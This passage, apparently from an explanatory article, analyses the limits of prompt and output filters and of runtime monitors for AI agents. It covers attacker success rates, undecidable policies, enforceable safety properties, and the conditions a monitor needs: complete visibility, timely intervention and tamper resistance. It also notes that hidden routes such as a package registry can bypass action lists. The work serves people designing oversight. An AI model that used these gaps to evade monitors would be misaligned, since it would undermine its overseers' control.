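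This filter is only a theoretical possibility. If each possible answer had a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-token answer, a list that covered 99.9 per cent of the probability would need more than 10⁴⁵ entries. Someone would also have to classify all of them correctly, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every list. But because such a filter is possible in theory, undecidability alone can't prove that a filter has a high error rate.

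A low average error rate is less reassuring when some users are looking for mistakes. Let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the smallest loss this causes. The expected loss per use is then at least

α · σ · λ.

If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in 100 succeeds and each success costs at least a million dollars, the expected loss is at least one dollar per use. For a service with ten million uses a day, that is at least ten million dollars a day, however accurate the filter is for everyone else. This calculation also applies to decidable policies, because a real filter for one can still make mistakes, though σ is zero if the filter is sound.

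Computing time can be another obstacle to filtering. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that some models have no efficient prompt filter and that efficient output filters are impossible in some settings.

Blocking more texts makes it easier for a filter to be sound, but Amer and colleagues argue that the filter might then block a warning, a remedy, or a criticism that would have revealed a flaw in the policy. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that any of the blocked texts are valuable. Several texts can also meet the same need, so a filter can block infinitely many permitted texts and still let through one version of everything that matters. Whether it does depends on the filter and the policy.

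### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

The program in the earlier example runs a Turing machine M and then deletes a file. A filter has to classify the program before it runs, so an exact filter would have to determine whether M halts. A monitor can let the program start. If M never halts, the program runs forever without deleting anything, and the monitor never has to intervene. If M halts, the monitor detects the attempted deletion and stops the program before the file is deleted.

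Given a fixed list of forbidden actions, such a monitor prevents every action on the list and never stops a program that wouldn't have performed one. It only has to check whether the program's next action is on the list. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a program that must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever write there, but a monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the program when it is about to do so.

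A monitor can also enforce rules about the order of actions. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, describes one that allows a program to read files and to send messages, but not to send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states:

| State | Program tries to read a file | Program tries to send a message | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | allow, change state | allow | allow |
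| File read | allow | stop the program | allow |

Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given finite sequence of actions is forbidden. Here, a forbidden sequence stays forbidden whatever the program does afterwards. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for filters, because the monitor only has to check the actions so far and the next one.

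Because a monitor waits until a program is running, it may stop the program halfway through a task, such as after withdrawing money from one account but before depositing it in another. Hamlen and colleagues note that someone may then have to undo the unfinished work, whereas a check that finds the problem before the program runs leaves nothing to undo.

### Rules that a monitor can't enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor whose only power is to stop a program can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property forbids a "bad thing" recognisable after finitely many steps. "No message after reading a file" is a safety property. "Every customer who pays will eventually receive the service" isn't, because however long a customer has waited, the service could still come. After a customer pays, a monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except provide the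 service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

Rules about what a program reveals can be unenforceable for another reason. Whether a program's output gives away a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that.

Some safety properties are also unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program, so the monitor can't prevent the violation. Stopping the program would prevent the violation if the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds.

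Hamlen and colleagues later showed that a monitor may detect a violation too late to stop it. Suppose that a service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The rule is that no program may use the resource after announcing that it has finished. A monitor can easily detect such a use, but by then a second program may have the resource too, and the monitor can't stop either of them. To block the false announcement instead, the monitor would have to predict whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem. Waiting therefore works only if the monitor can still prevent the forbidden event when it is about to happen.

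A monitor's intervention can also break a rule. If the monitor can only end the program, it can't enforce a rule that the program must write a log entry before ending.

Changing a program or its surroundings can sometimes enforce a rule that a monitor can't. Hamlen and colleagues describe a directory that contains a secret file. Programs may list the directory, but each must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. No algorithm can decide which programs obey this rule, and no monitor can enforce it. But one can rewrite every program so that its directory listing omits the secret file, without finding out which programs would have broken the rule. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

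Even for a simple list of forbidden actions, the guarantee holds only if the monitor meets Schneider's conditions. It must see every relevant action, be able to stop the program in time, and be safe from tampering by the program. The list must also be complete. A rule against sending messages works only if it covers every way to send one, and Schneider warns that some of these may be hidden deep in the system. The package registry in the July 2026 incident was one such overlooked route.

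### When the action is sending a text

Ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, can also do harm through their content. A monitor can exactly enforce a ban on all emails, on emails to certain addresses or on emails that contain certain phrases. But if the policy forbids only emails with false statements of arithmetic, the monitor has to judge each text before it goes out. Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor can enforce a policy on texts exactly if the policy is undecidable. Watching the agent's earlier actions doesn't help, because the agent could write any text and send it straight away.

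No filter can recognise every file-deleting script an agent might write without also blocking harmless ones. But a monitor on the computer that runs the script can stop the deletion when the script attempts it. This is why Amer and colleagues favour controlling an agent's actions at the boundary of the system over judging the text that requests them.

For rules that depend on what a text means, one recommendation is to specify a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and attacker for which it should hold. If a person reads the text and acts on it, a monitor may have no later chance to intervene, so any automatic check has to rely on the text alone.
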